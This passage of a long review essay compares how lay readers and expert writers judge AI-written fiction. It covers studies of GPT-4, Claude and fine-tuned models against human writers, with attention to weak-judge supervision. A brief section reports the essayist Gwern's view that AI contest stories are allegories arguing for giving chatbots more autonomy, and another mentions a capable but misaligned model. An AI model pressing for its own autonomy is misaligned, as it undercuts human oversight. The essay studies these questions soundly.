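| Is there sophisticated metaphor, idiom or allusion? | 6 | 36 | 14 | 89 | 0.37 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 8 | 19 | 33 | 92 | 0.48 |
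| **Flexibility** | | | | | |
| Are inner life and outward action in balance? | 17 | 19 | 36 | 92 | 0.32 |
| Are there varied, convincing points of view? | 8 | 17 | 19 | 72 | 0.44 |
| Are the turns both surprising and fitting? | 11 | 19 | 31 | 89 | 0.39 |
| **Originality** | | | | | |
| Is the form original? | 3 | 8 | 0 | 64 | 0.41 |
| Is it free of clichés? | 3 | 44 | 19 | 92 | 0.40 |
| Would an average reader get an original idea from it? | 0 | 19 | 11 | 75 | 0.66 |
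| **Elaboration** | | | | | |
| Is the world believable to the senses? | 17 | 42 | 58 | 94 | 0.33 |
| Are the characters complex enough? | 8 | 17 | 17 | 61 | 0.31 |
| Is there meaning beneath the surface? | 3 | 11 | 6 | 89 | 0.66 |
| **Average** | 8.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 84.7 | 0.41 |

The AI stories did best on pacing and sensory detail, where GPT-4 and Claude passed about half the time. They fell furthest behind the human stories on subtext, the meaning a story conveys without stating it. Experts found subtext in 89 per cent of their readings of the *New Yorker* stories and in no more than 11 per cent of their readings of any model's stories. Subtext was also one of the two questions on which the experts agreed most. In their written reasons, they cited moralistic conclusions, unearned happy endings and stock images such as reality hitting a character like a tidal wave.

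An average kappa of 0.41 is moderate agreement. Experts agreed more on how many of the 14 tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69 between their totals. Part of that correlation comes from the size of the gap between the *New Yorker* story and the other three in each set. If two experts agreed only that the *New Yorker* story was much the best, their totals would still correlate, even if they disagreed completely about the other three. When the experts ranked the stories in each set, they put the *New Yorker* story first 32 times out of 36.

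The comparison was unequal because a magazine's editors had selected the human stories, while the models worked from a one-sentence summary of someone else's plot. The models also tended to write 20 to 50 per cent less than the researchers wanted, so the researchers had them extend their stories, in up to 20 rounds, until the lengths roughly matched. Those extensions may well have added padding and spoiled the pacing, but they are a less convincing explanation for the missing subtext.

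### A novelist against GPT-4

*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) gave the same assignment to GPT-4 Turbo and Patricio Pron, a prize-winning novelist whom the literary magazine *Granta* had named among the best young writers in Spanish. Each invented 30 film titles, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for every title on the combined list of 60. Pron wrote in Spanish, and GPT-4 wrote one version in Spanish and another in English.

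Six critics and literary scholars judged the 180 texts without knowing who had written them. Three read everything in Spanish, and three bilingual specialists in English literature compared Pron's Spanish texts with GPT-4's English ones. The rubric followed the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of a creative idea as new, surprising and valuable. The critics scored the originality and attractiveness of each text's title, style and theme separately, from 0 to 3. They also judged overall creativity, whether the author had a recognisable voice and whether the text belonged in an anthology.

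Pron outscored GPT-4 on every measure. He averaged 1.94 for creativity, roughly twice GPT-4's average. The gap was wider for originality of style, where he averaged 1.70 and GPT-4 scored 0.63 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. GPT-4 did receive the top mark for creativity 11 times, about 3 per cent of its 360 marks, but no two critics gave the top mark to the same text.

GPT-4 also wrote better when Pron supplied the title. Its marks for originality of style rose by 57 per cent and those for anthology potential by 45 per cent. Pron disliked GPT-4's titles and deliberately took them in other directions, and the texts he wrote for them scored slightly higher than those he wrote for his own. Pron's titles, though only a few words long, would count as expert help and break the rules of a sandwiching experiment. The result also depends partly on who wrote the prompt. Marco and colleagues deliberately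 kept theirs simple and didn't try to improve it.

### What editors change

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, paid writers to repair AI paragraphs, because a low mark for style doesn't show which sentence is at fault. The researchers collected 1,057 published paragraphs, about four-fifths of them literary fiction, and had GPT-4o turn each one into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B each wrote paragraphs for about a third of the instructions. In the prompt, the researchers also told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to aim for simplicity and subtext, so the writers were correcting faults that remained after the models had been told to avoid them.

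In a pilot, eight writers marked whatever bothered them in 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the 50 labels into seven categories, keeping a category only if at least four writers had raised it. Then 18 writers trained in creative writing edited the full set. They made 8,035 changes and assigned each to a category, using the "other" option only ten times.

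Awkward word choice and phrasing accounted for 28 per cent of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20 per cent, needless exposition for 18 per cent and cliché for 17 per cent. Purple prose, lack of specific detail and inconsistent tense made up the remaining 17 per cent or so. The invented examples below show three of the categories.

| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cliché (a worn-out phrase or idea) | Her heart pounded like a drum as the doctor opened the folder. | The doctor opened the folder, and she counted the staples. |
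| Needless exposition (stating what the reader can infer) | He set out two plates, then put one back in the cupboard. He still missed his wife terribly. | He set out two plates, then put one back in the cupboard. |
| Purple prose (ornament that gets in the way) | Evening poured its molten sorrow over the slumbering rooftops of the weary town. | The sun went down behind the garages. |

All three models had much the same faults in similar proportions, although GPT-4o produced a little more purple prose and Llama a little more needless exposition. The writers, who did not know which model had written what, rated the three about equally. The models also tended to use the same words and phrases. "Unspoken" appeared in about 15 per cent of the AI paragraphs, and phrases such as "a mix of" and "the weight of" were common in the AI paragraphs but rare or absent in the published originals. Chakrabarty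 and colleagues suspect that the companies' training data overlap, or that some models were trained on the output of others.

Writers did not always agree on what to fix or why. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, and one made about nine changes per paragraph while the other two each made about six. The passages they marked overlapped moderately. All three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and the third called it needless exposition. The percentages therefore make the categories look more separate than they are.

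A larger weakness is that nobody edited any human-written paragraphs. Editors who are paid to improve a text will find something to change, and they would surely have marked some clichés in the *New Yorker* too. The edits therefore show what experts dislike in AI prose, but not how much more common those faults are there than in human prose. The word counts are better evidence of that difference, because the researchers made the same counts in the published originals.

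In the edits, paragraphs that writers rated highly contained fewer clichés and less awkward phrasing than those they rated poorly, but about as much needless exposition. An expert could apparently enjoy a paragraph and still want to cut the sentence that explained it. Training a model on overall ratings like these would therefore discourage clichés but do very little to discourage needless exposition, even though the raters were experts. Edits do record objections to exposition, and *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses rewards based on edits to align language models.

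Chakrabarty and colleagues also showed language models examples of the writers' edits and had them find and rewrite faults in other paragraphs. Experts preferred the models' rewrites to the originals, though they liked the human-edited versions best. The models could evidently write somewhat better than they did when simply asked to write, which is close to what Bowman and colleagues mean by a capable but misaligned model.

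### Whether experts were marking down suspected AI

Experts may have been harsh because they guessed that an AI had written the text. Raj, Berg and Seamans found that readers rate a text lower once they believe AI was involved, and nothing suggests that professional writers react differently. In *Art or Artifice?*, experts attributed more than 80 per cent of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories to AI. The critics in *Pron vs Prompt* became better at recognising GPT-4's texts as they read more of them, and the bilingual critics could have identified GPT-4's English texts by language alone, since it wrote all of them. The writers in the editing pilot knew from the start that they were correcting AI text.

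Claude 1.3's stories are the best evidence that suspicion was not the main cause of the gap. Experts attributed them to an amateur writer more often than to AI, yet they passed only 30 per cent of the tests, hardly more than GPT-4's 28 per cent. If suspicion had produced most of the gap, Claude 1.3's stories should have scored much closer to the *New Yorker*'s 85 per cent. This evidence is not conclusive, because experts guessed who wrote the stories only after answering the 14 questions and may have had other suspicions while reading.

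A cleaner experiment would tell some experts that humans wrote every text and others that AI wrote every text, as Porter and Machery did with lay readers. Even then, an expert who has learned to associate "a mix of pride and fear" with chatbots may dislike the phrase partly for that reason, while a reader who had never used a chatbot might find it only a little flat.

### Which human writers the AI has to beat

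The gap shrinks when the human writers are less distinguished than Pron and the *New Yorker*'s authors, who set a very high standard. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) took the openings of 25 Japanese stories by professional and amateur writers, some of whom had won minor awards, and prepared four endings for each. The story's author wrote the first, ChatGPT-4 wrote the second from the opening alone and the third with detailed instructions, and the fourth was ChatGPT-4's text edited by the story's author.

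Fifty-eight people with backgrounds in creative writing ranked the endings without knowing how each was written. On average they put the edited AI endings first, the authors' own second, the AI endings with detailed instructions third and the unassisted AI endings last. The differences were small compared with the spread of rankings within each group, and the clearest was between the edited and the unassisted AI endings. Participants also rated the edited endings lowest for originality, so the author's editing seems to have made them more polished but less distinctive in style.

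Experts rejected particular AI texts that researchers had set beside some of the best short fiction available, which doesn't show that they reject AI fiction in general. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a 2026 survey, describes conflicting findings, including one in which GPT-4's stories were statistically indistinguishable from highly rated human stories in empathy and emotional engagement.

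*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) lists six comparisons of AI and human writing. The AI lost only in the two where literary experts judged professional authors, *Art or Artifice?* and *Pron vs Prompt*. It roughly tied where writing students judged other students' work, and won where lay readers judged average writers. It also won where lay readers judged famous poets, in Porter and Machery's experiment, so the quality of the human writing can't explain the whole pattern. However, lay readers in these experiments never saw Pron's synopses or the *New Yorker* stories, and Marco and colleagues leave open whether they would have minded the same faults as the experts.

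### Stories by newer models

Screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other professional writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons between newer models for Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. The tasks ranged from stories to business emails. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places. Claude Fable 5 is first in the later ranking on Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*. The comparisons included no human writing, so a high rank shows only that writers preferred one model to another. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that expert judgement is worth paying for.

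The writers' comments are more informative than the ranks. They praised Gemini 3 Pro for specific details, such as how a grandmother cooked adobo, and Opus 4.5 for a natural voice and quiet humour. The 2024 editors often had to add these qualities by hand. Other responses still had the old faults. One writer counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of a story about leaving school, and another complained of stock characters, including a lonely old lady and a grumpy man who never change.

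An automated grader preferred the story with all the metaphors. This grader is a language model that produces the scores for EQ-Bench, a popular creative writing ranking. Surge AI found that it agreed with expert writers as little as 43 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) reports a similar failure on independent material, where EQ-Bench gave stories by its leading models between 81 and 84 points and scored every collection of human stories lower, including a set from the *New Yorker*. In *Art or Artifice?*, the models' answers to the 14 questions barely correlated with the experts'. A language model would therefore not necessarily be a stronger judge than lay readers.

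*Spoiler Alert* proposes a measure of tension based on forecasting how a story will end. On this measure, *New Yorker* stories scored 0.765 and stories by EQ-Bench's top ten models scored 0.63, with amateur fiction in between. The professional stories kept 52 per cent of their peaks in tension, compared with 23 per cent for the AI stories, which raised a question and then answered it almost at once.

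The comparison of narrative features in *StoryScope* (2026) is consistent with this. AI stories scored about 20 per cent higher for explicit moralising and tended to follow a single line of events with few loose ends. They also overdid physical sensation, giving a character a tight chest, cold sweat and a dimming lamp where a person might write that she felt afraid. This looks like the advice to "show, don't tell" applied to every emotion, although the stories still state their themes.

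Neither comparison used expert verdicts, and a tidy plot is not always a fault. But the traits they measured closely match the experts' earlier complaints about missing subtext, needless exposition and unearned endings. It is harder to show that a fault has disappeared, because these projects did not run the 14 tests or the editing exercise on newer models. Cliché and clumsy phrasing have probably declined in the best models, judging by comments from Surge AI's writers. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool developed with writers, also reports that each generation of models appears to write better. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports that experts preferred AI passages after fine-tuning, which suggests that each of these faults can be avoided.

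### Longer works and an AI fiction contest

A model has more chances to contradict itself in a book than in a paragraph. Surge AI mentions stories in which a character sits in a diner booth and later falls off a chair that was never there. But recent models seem fairly good at keeping track of the basics. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compares a specialised model with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on seven benchmarks drawn from narrative theory. Opus 4.8 beat the specialised model at keeping a character's goal active, making the opening situation clear and keeping the point of view consistent.

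Both general-purpose models scored below 8 per cent for leaving a mystery unresolved, while the specialised model scored 32 per cent. All three did rather badly at giving background information only when the story needed it. The specialised model's developers chose these benchmarks and were testing their own product, so its lead deserves some caution. The uneven results of the other two models, which are good at clarity but bad at withholding information, are more informative.

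There is less evidence on whole books. For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people fluent in English rated ten AI-written books, one from each of ten models, and gave average scores above 4 out of 5 for coherence and fluency. These scores are weak evidence of how an editor would judge the same books, because agreement between raters was low (0.17, where 1 is perfect) and being fluent in English doesn't make someone an expert in fiction.

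Professional writers can also fail to recognize AI prose in short pieces. Mark Lawrence (2025) reports that after his blog test of fantasy stories, one participating author took the test too, got four out of five guesses wrong and chose two AI stories as the best. This is only one person's result on a handful of texts.

The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop contest invited only AI-written fiction. In The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a literary blogger's first impression was that the results were "not slop" but not especially good, which the blogger also thought true of much human fiction. In comments quoted in a Hacker News thread by networked, *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the essayist Gwern argues that many of the stories are veiled allegories about chatbots, usually about their powerlessness and the moral case for giving them more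 autonomy. Most of the judges had not noticed this while reading the semifinalists. Allegories are easy to find when a reader is looking for them, so others may disagree with Gwern. If Gwern is right, careful judges missed a recurring message, perhaps because each story made sense without it.

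## Lay and expert readers judging the same passages

To compare lay and expert readers fairly, researchers have to give both groups the same texts. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), by Marzena Karpinska, Nader Akoury and Mohit Iyyer, describes an early experiment of this kind. English teachers and workers on Amazon's online task platform rated stories by people and by a language model. The teachers distinguished between the human and model stories, but the workers did not, despite strict screening. The workers' judgements improved when they saw human stories alongside the model's.

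Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared lay readers with experts who were trained writers, using newer models. The two groups disagreed about passages from prompted models, but both preferred the AI passages after the researchers had fine-tuned a model on an author's books.

### How the experiment worked

Five doctoral students in English literature helped the researchers choose 50 authors with distinctive styles, including Virginia Woolf, Ernest Hemingway, Sally Rooney and Han Kang. For each author, the researchers took a published passage and prepared a detailed description of its content. The task was to write a new passage of up to 450 words with the same content, in the author's style. The prompt also included 20 excerpts from the author's work and a description of the style.

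Twenty-eight writers produced the human passages. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, which describes the same experiment, 27 of them had finished an MFA or were studying for one, and the other was listed as having a PhD in English. They chose which authors to imitate, earned $75 for each passage and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total.

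The researchers gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and each model wrote one passage per author. They then paired every human passage with an AI passage imitating the same author.

The 28 writers were also the expert judges, and the 516 lay readers were college graduates from the United States and Britain. To judge quality, readers saw a pair of passages and chose the better-written one. To judge style, they also saw the original passage and chose the closer imitation. Three experts and 19 lay readers judged each pair on each question, with 21 lay readers for the fine-tuned passages. Experts made 1,440 of the 10,920 judgements.

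### What each group preferred

The table gives the odds ratios and the AI text's win rates. For the prompted models, the win rates are averages over all three.

| Question and AI text | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: AI win rate | Lay readers: odds ratio | Lay readers: AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
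| Style, prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

When experts judged style, they chose passages from fine-tuned AI about 2.9 times as often as human ones (74 per cent against 26). Chakrabarty and colleagues call this an eight-fold preference, but their odds ratio of 8.16 is the square of the plain odds. When the AI text came from prompting instead, experts chose the human passage about 2.7 times as often as the AI one. The researchers call this a six- to eight-fold preference, but the odds ratio of 0.13 is also squared.

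Lay and expert readers still disagree substantially about prompted text. On the same 150 pairs, lay readers chose the AI passage for quality 57 per cent of the time and experts 27 per cent. A reward model fitted to the lay choices would score the AI passages about 0.3 points above the human ones, while one fitted to the expert choices would score them about 1 point below.

Lay readers did not simply like everything a model wrote, and experts did not dislike all of it equally. These are the win rates for quality by model:

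| AI text | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |

Experts split almost evenly between Claude's passages and the human ones. The margin of error runs from 33 to 54 per cent, so the data don't show a clear expert preference for the human passages. The reported rejection of prompted AI text therefore applies mostly to GPT-4o and Gemini.

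GPT-4o is the most worrying case for supervision by weaker judges. Lay readers liked its passages at least as much as Claude's, but experts chose them less than half as often. A developer choosing between the two models on lay verdicts alone would have had no reason to prefer Claude. The comparison is indirect because the researchers compared each model's passages with different human ones, but that alone probably doesn't explain a 24-point gap among experts.

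The wording of the quality question may have helped the AI with lay readers. The question listed coherence, fluency (explained as natural and smooth writing) and effectiveness as things to consider, but not originality or subtext. Smoothness is a strength of chatbot prose. Experts answered the same question and still preferred the human passages, so the wording can't explain the gap by itself, but it might have had more influence on readers without firm standards of their own.

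Experts also agreed with one another far more than lay readers did. For prompted text, Fleiss' kappa among experts was 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for style. For text from fine-tuned models, it was 0.67 for quality and 0.54 for style. Among the 516 lay readers, kappa stayed between about 0.08 and 0.26.

### What fine-tuning changed

For the second part of the experiment, the researchers bought the works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each excerpt. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, training it to produce each excerpt from its description. They excluded from the training data the passages that the test would ask for. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human imitations of the same author, making 90 pairs.

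Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for the same number of words from the human writers. The $81 does not include the cost of turning the raw output into a publishable book.

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's win rate for quality by 38 percentage points among experts (from about 19% to 58%, with the difference calculated before rounding) and by 8 points, about a fifth as much, among lay readers. If the lay verdicts had been the only evidence, fine-tuning would have looked like a small improvement to a model that was already doing well.

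Lay readers responded much more on style, where GPT-4o's win rate rose by 28 points with them and 42 points with experts. They had the original passage to compare with, which may have made the improvement easier to see. That would fit the early finding that crowdworkers judged better with a human story beside the model's. But the original did not help them much with the prompted passages, where they chose the AI about half the time and experts chose it only 29 per cent of the time.

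These before-and-after figures are approximate because the prompted passages covered all 50 authors, the fine-tuned ones covered only 30, and nobody compared a fine-tuned passage directly with a prompted one.

### How firmly experts preferred the fine-tuned passages

The experts' preference for quality after fine-tuning was modest, and less certain than the published margin of error (52 to 64 per cent) suggests. The margin accounts for each expert judging many pairs, but not for the small number of texts.

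The published figures contain enough information to work out how the experts voted. They chose the AI passage in 57.8 per cent of individual judgements, a majority of the three judges chose it in 62.2 per cent of pairs, and kappa was 0.67. Only one division of the 90 pairs fits all three numbers:

| How the three experts voted on quality | Fine-tuned pairs |
|---|---|
| All three for the AI passage | 39 |
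| Two to one for the AI passage | 17 |
| Two to one for the human passage | 5 |
| All three for the human passage | 29 |

The experts were unanimous about three-quarters of the time, but 29 of their 68 unanimous verdicts favored the human writer. Fine-tuning had produced some AI passages that experts clearly preferred to human ones, but it had not made AI passages reliably better.

Because the experts agreed so much, their 270 judgements provide less evidence than 270 independent ones would. Treating each pair as one observation widens the range for the win rate to about 49–67 per cent, which just includes an even split. Counting only the majority verdict for each pair gives a range of 52–72 per cent. Each AI passage also appeared in three pairs, so both ranges are probably still too narrow.

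The evidence that experts stopped preferring the human passages is much stronger than the evidence that they now preferred the AI ones. These corrections are far too small to remove a rise from 19 to 58 per cent. The experts' preference for the AI passages on style is also well supported, since a majority of experts chose the AI passage in 81 per cent of pairs.

With both groups of readers combined, the AI's win rate for quality varied by author, from 49 per cent for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 93 per cent for Cheryl Strayed. Lay readers made 63 of the 72 judgements for each author, so these figures mainly reflect lay opinion.

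The fine-tuned model failed clearly on the style of only one author, Tony Tulathimutte, where its win rate was 18 per cent. Paramveer Dhillon, one of the researchers, offers two explanations in the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026). Tulathimutte has published few books, which left little text to train on, and his transgressive humour, internet slang and abrupt changes of tone are hard to reproduce without making them bland. The second seems more likely, because Chakrabarty and colleagues found no detectable link between the amount of training text and the AI's success across the 30 authors, whose training texts ranged from about 0.9 to 10.9 million tokens. But Tulathimutte had the least text, so his case alone can't show which explanation is right.

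### Majority votes and a larger group of lay readers

Two sets of figures for this experiment are in circulation, one counting majority votes and the other individual judgements. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports the majority votes of the three experts who judged each pair, which favoured human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases with prompting and AI writing in about 62 per cent after fine-tuning. In individual judgements, experts chose the human passage 73 per cent of the time with prompting and the AI passage 58 per cent of the time after fine-tuning.

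Majority voting exaggerates any preference readers have. If three experts each had a 73 per cent chance of choosing the human passage and decided independently, a majority would choose it about 82 per cent of the time. The vote is a reasonable way to decide which passage in a pair is better, but its result shouldn't be treated as the share of readers who preferred one.

The lay results also changed as the sample grew. The first version of Chakrabarty and colleagues' paper had 131 lay readers, with five judging each pair, and the later version had 516. The expert results stayed the same.

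| Question and AI text | 131 lay readers: odds ratio | AI win rate | 516 lay readers: odds ratio | AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 1.55 | 55% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 2.42 | 61% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, prompted | 0.86 | 48% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned | 8.29 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The win rates for the smaller group are converted from its odds ratios. The text of the first version gives 61 per cent as the rate at which lay readers preferred prompted AI text on quality, but that doesn't match its odds ratio of 1.55 and looks like a mistake.

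With 516 lay readers, a gap of 12 percentage points between lay and expert readers remained in individual judgements after fine-tuning, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups favoured the fine-tuned passages, but lay readers did so more strongly. The groups had seemed to converge in the smaller sample of 131 lay readers, for which *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports that the gap on quality shrank from 38.7 to 6.7 points.

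The rise from 61 to 70 per cent is a problem in itself. The margins of error around the two odds ratios don't overlap, so the readers who joined later probably liked the fine-tuned passages more than the first group had, even though both groups came from the same recruitment site under similar rules. Lay readers' verdict can shift by several points depending on who signs up, even in a carefully run experiment.

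### AI detectors and clichés

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the passages through two AI detectors. Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted AI passages and 3 per cent (one of 30) of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91 per cent of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any human passage at the researchers' strict threshold.

The researchers then tested whether readers disliked passages that Pangram rated as more AI-written on a scale from 0 to 1. In the prompted comparisons, their model put an expert's estimated chance of choosing a passage for quality at 69 per cent if it scored 0.1 and 31 per cent if it scored 0.9. For lay readers, the chance rose from 44 to 56 per cent. When the AI was fine-tuned, experts no longer favoured passages with lower scores.

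This adds very little to the main result as evidence of why experts disliked the AI passages, because the score was almost equivalent to a label for who wrote the text. Nearly all the human passages scored close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI passages scored close to 1. Moving from a score of 0 to 1 lowered the log-odds of an expert's choice by 2.01, and switching from a human to an AI passage lowered them by 2.02. After fine-tuning, so few passages had high scores that the estimate for a score of 0.9 could lie anywhere from 37 to 89 per cent.

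The analysis of clichés is more useful because cliché density varies within each kind of text. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, listed possible clichés in each passage. Two of the researchers checked the lists separately and kept only the phrases they both considered clichés. Cliché density is the percentage of a passage's words in those phrases. Its correlation with Pangram's score was 0.60.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of a link between two things passes through a third. For the prompted passages, it attributed 16.4 per cent of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices to cliché density. Three measured features of style, including cliché density, together accounted for 25.4 per cent. After fine-tuning, the share for cliché density was 1.3 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

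Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removed the model's stylistic quirks rather than hiding them. That is plausible for clichés, but these measurements don't explain about three-quarters of the experts' aversion to prompted text. Needless exposition and missing subtext are obvious candidates for the rest. Professional writers had complained about both in earlier experiments, and counting clichés wouldn't detect them. Mediation analysis also can't prove a cause. A direct test would be to remove only the clichés from prompted passages and ask the experts to choose again.

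### Limits of the experiment

The task left out much of what makes fiction difficult, because the writers and models received the content of each scene in detail. In one passage, Junot Díaz's narrator, who has cheated on his fiancée with fifty women, takes her on trips to three countries, including one to a New Zealand beach from the film *The Piano*. The human and AI imitations that the researchers reproduce all contain these details. Díaz had already decided what should happen, in what order, and where the scene should end. An AI that gives its own stories tidy, unearned endings could still do well at this exercise.

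A 450-word passage also gives a model little chance to lose track of a plot. Dhillon told the University of Michigan School of Information that he was fairly confident models could imitate style in longer works too, but he said plot, character and pacing across a whole book were a bigger challenge. He expected good results to depend on a writer editing the text and redirecting the model scene by scene.

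The fine-tuned models were trained on the same task as the test. Their training data paired many descriptions of an author's scenes with the author's text, and on average it contained 583 times as many tokens as the prompt. The human writers had the 20 excerpts in the prompt and whatever they remembered from their own reading. Novelists don't usually work from a summary of someone else's scene, so an advantage on this task may not carry over to original fiction.

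The researchers also regenerated any fine-tuned passage that omitted part of the required content or reproduced phrases from the original. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, spelling, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages. The human passages apparently kept their mistakes. In an imitation of Marilynne Robinson reproduced in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, the narrator wants to put up "a status" among the trees, where the writer clearly meant a statue. Mistakes like this probably don't explain a large shift in preference, but they could matter here because the experts' final preference for the AI was only 8 points above an even split.

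The researchers didn't ask readers to compare the quality of the AI passages with that of the famous authors' originals, because readers might have recognised the originals or found them online. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on Han Kang's books can compete with a talented young writer imitating her, but not that the model writes as well as Han Kang, or better than the young writer would in their own style.

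Another problem is that the experts were both writers and judges. All 28 were aged 25 to 35 and came from a few American programmes, so they may have recognised a classmate's habits. They had also attempted the task themselves and knew how a human imitation tends to look. Similar training may have given them similar tastes, which would raise their kappa without making them more correct. Favouritism towards fellow writers would help explain why they rejected the prompted passages, but it would also make their later preference for the fine-tuned ones harder to dismiss.

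The groups differed in pay as well as expertise. Experts earned $7.50 for each comparison of quality, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded lay readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people take around four minutes to read two 450-word passages, so many skimmers would have passed. A requirement to explain each choice in two or three sentences should have caught some of them. Careless choices would pull the win rate towards 50 per cent and lower kappa, so they can't explain the lay preference for AI text, but they could explain part of the difference in agreement between the groups and part of the weak lay response to fine-tuning on quality.

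All the models date from 2024. In the first version of their paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues expected the results to hold for later models because, they argued, language models' writing had not improved over time. This looks doubtful in late 2026. Professional writers have praised newer models for specific detail and natural voice, and even in this experiment Claude 3.5 Sonnet came much closer to the human writers than the other two models did. Experts might reject prompted text from a current model less often, or not at all. The lay preference for AI text is less likely to have disappeared, since lay readers already favoured the older models.

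### Smaller tests

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the *New York Times* quiz as one of two outside results that support their own. Readers in the quiz chose AI passages 54 per cent of the time, close to the 57 per cent preference for prompted text among the study's lay readers. The quiz had no separate expert group, so it can't confirm the reversal among experts.

The other is an informal test that used fine-tuned imitations of the novelist Vauhini Vara's work, which she described in the *New Yorker* in 2025. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues' summary, even accomplished novelists struggled to tell the imitations from human writing. This agrees with the detector results and extends them to writers more established than the 28 in the experiment. But readers who fail to identify an imitation don't necessarily prefer it, and a test built around one author can't show how imitations of other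 authors would fare.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues, 2025), a study of Spanish microfiction (stories of up to 300 words), seems at first to offer a second comparison of experts and ordinary readers. It introduces a questionnaire based on how publishers assess manuscripts. Ten of the 15 questions use a scale from 1 to 5 and ask, for example, whether a story allows more than a literal reading and whether the reader would recommend it.

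Five literary scholars with doctorates used the questionnaire to rate six stories by human authors. Sixteen members of a reading club used it to rate six AI stories, three by ChatGPT-3.5 and three by Monterroso, a version of the older model GPT-2 that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 1,200 Spanish microfictions. Because the two groups read different stories, their scores can't show whether the groups disagree.

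The reading club's leaders were the only other people who rated the same AI stories as its members. Some of the tables label the leaders literary experts. The spread of their scores suggests that there were two, one of whom was a published writer. The leaders gave the ChatGPT stories an average of 3.3 and the Monterroso stories 2.2, while the members gave them 2.8 and 2.6. Both groups preferred ChatGPT's stories, but the leaders' average scores for the two models were much further apart.

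Monterroso's low scores also show that fine-tuning on good fiction doesn't guarantee good results. GPT-2 was far weaker than GPT-4o, and its fine-tuning set was small and drawn from a whole genre rather than one author.

Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues suggest that AI stories may satisfy casual readers more than experts. But in their one direct comparison, the leaders, who were the "experts", rated ChatGPT's stories higher than the members did. The comparison covered only six stories and about two "experts", so it is very weak evidence for either view.

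## Whether the two groups differ in taste or lay readers miss faults

A sandwiching experiment needs a final judge whose verdict is better than the supervisors'. When an editor and a lay reader disagree about a story, the editor may have seen a fault that the lay reader missed, or both may have noticed the same things and liked different ones. In the second case, lay readers aren't weaker judges, and a model trained on their choices has learned to please one audience instead of another.

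Lay readers probably miss some faults and don't mind others, depending on the reader and the fault. Most experiments can't separate the two explanations, because a reader who overlooks a quality makes the same choice as one who doesn't care about it.

### A model of each reader's taste

Marco and colleagues make the most detailed case for taste in *The Reader is the Metric*. They pooled 1,471 stories and synopses from five earlier experiments, along with the scores that 101 readers had given them, and tried to work out what each reader was rewarding. They start from the idea that readers add up a text's qualities and give some of them more weight than others:

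$$U_j(x) = \sum_{f} w_{jf}\, x_f$$

Here $x_f$ is the amount of feature $f$ in text $x$, $w_{jf}$ is how much reader $j$ cares about that feature, and $U_j(x)$ is how much reader $j$ likes the text. Suppose passage A scores 0.9 for readability and 0.3 for thematic development, while passage B scores 0.4 and 0.8.

| Reader's weights | Passage A | Passage B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability 0.7, theme 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72 | 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52 | A |
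| Readability 0.3, theme 0.7 | 0.27 + 0.21 = 0.48 | 0.12 + 0.56 = 0.68 | B |

Neither reader has made a mistake. They agree about what is in the two passages and disagree only about what matters.

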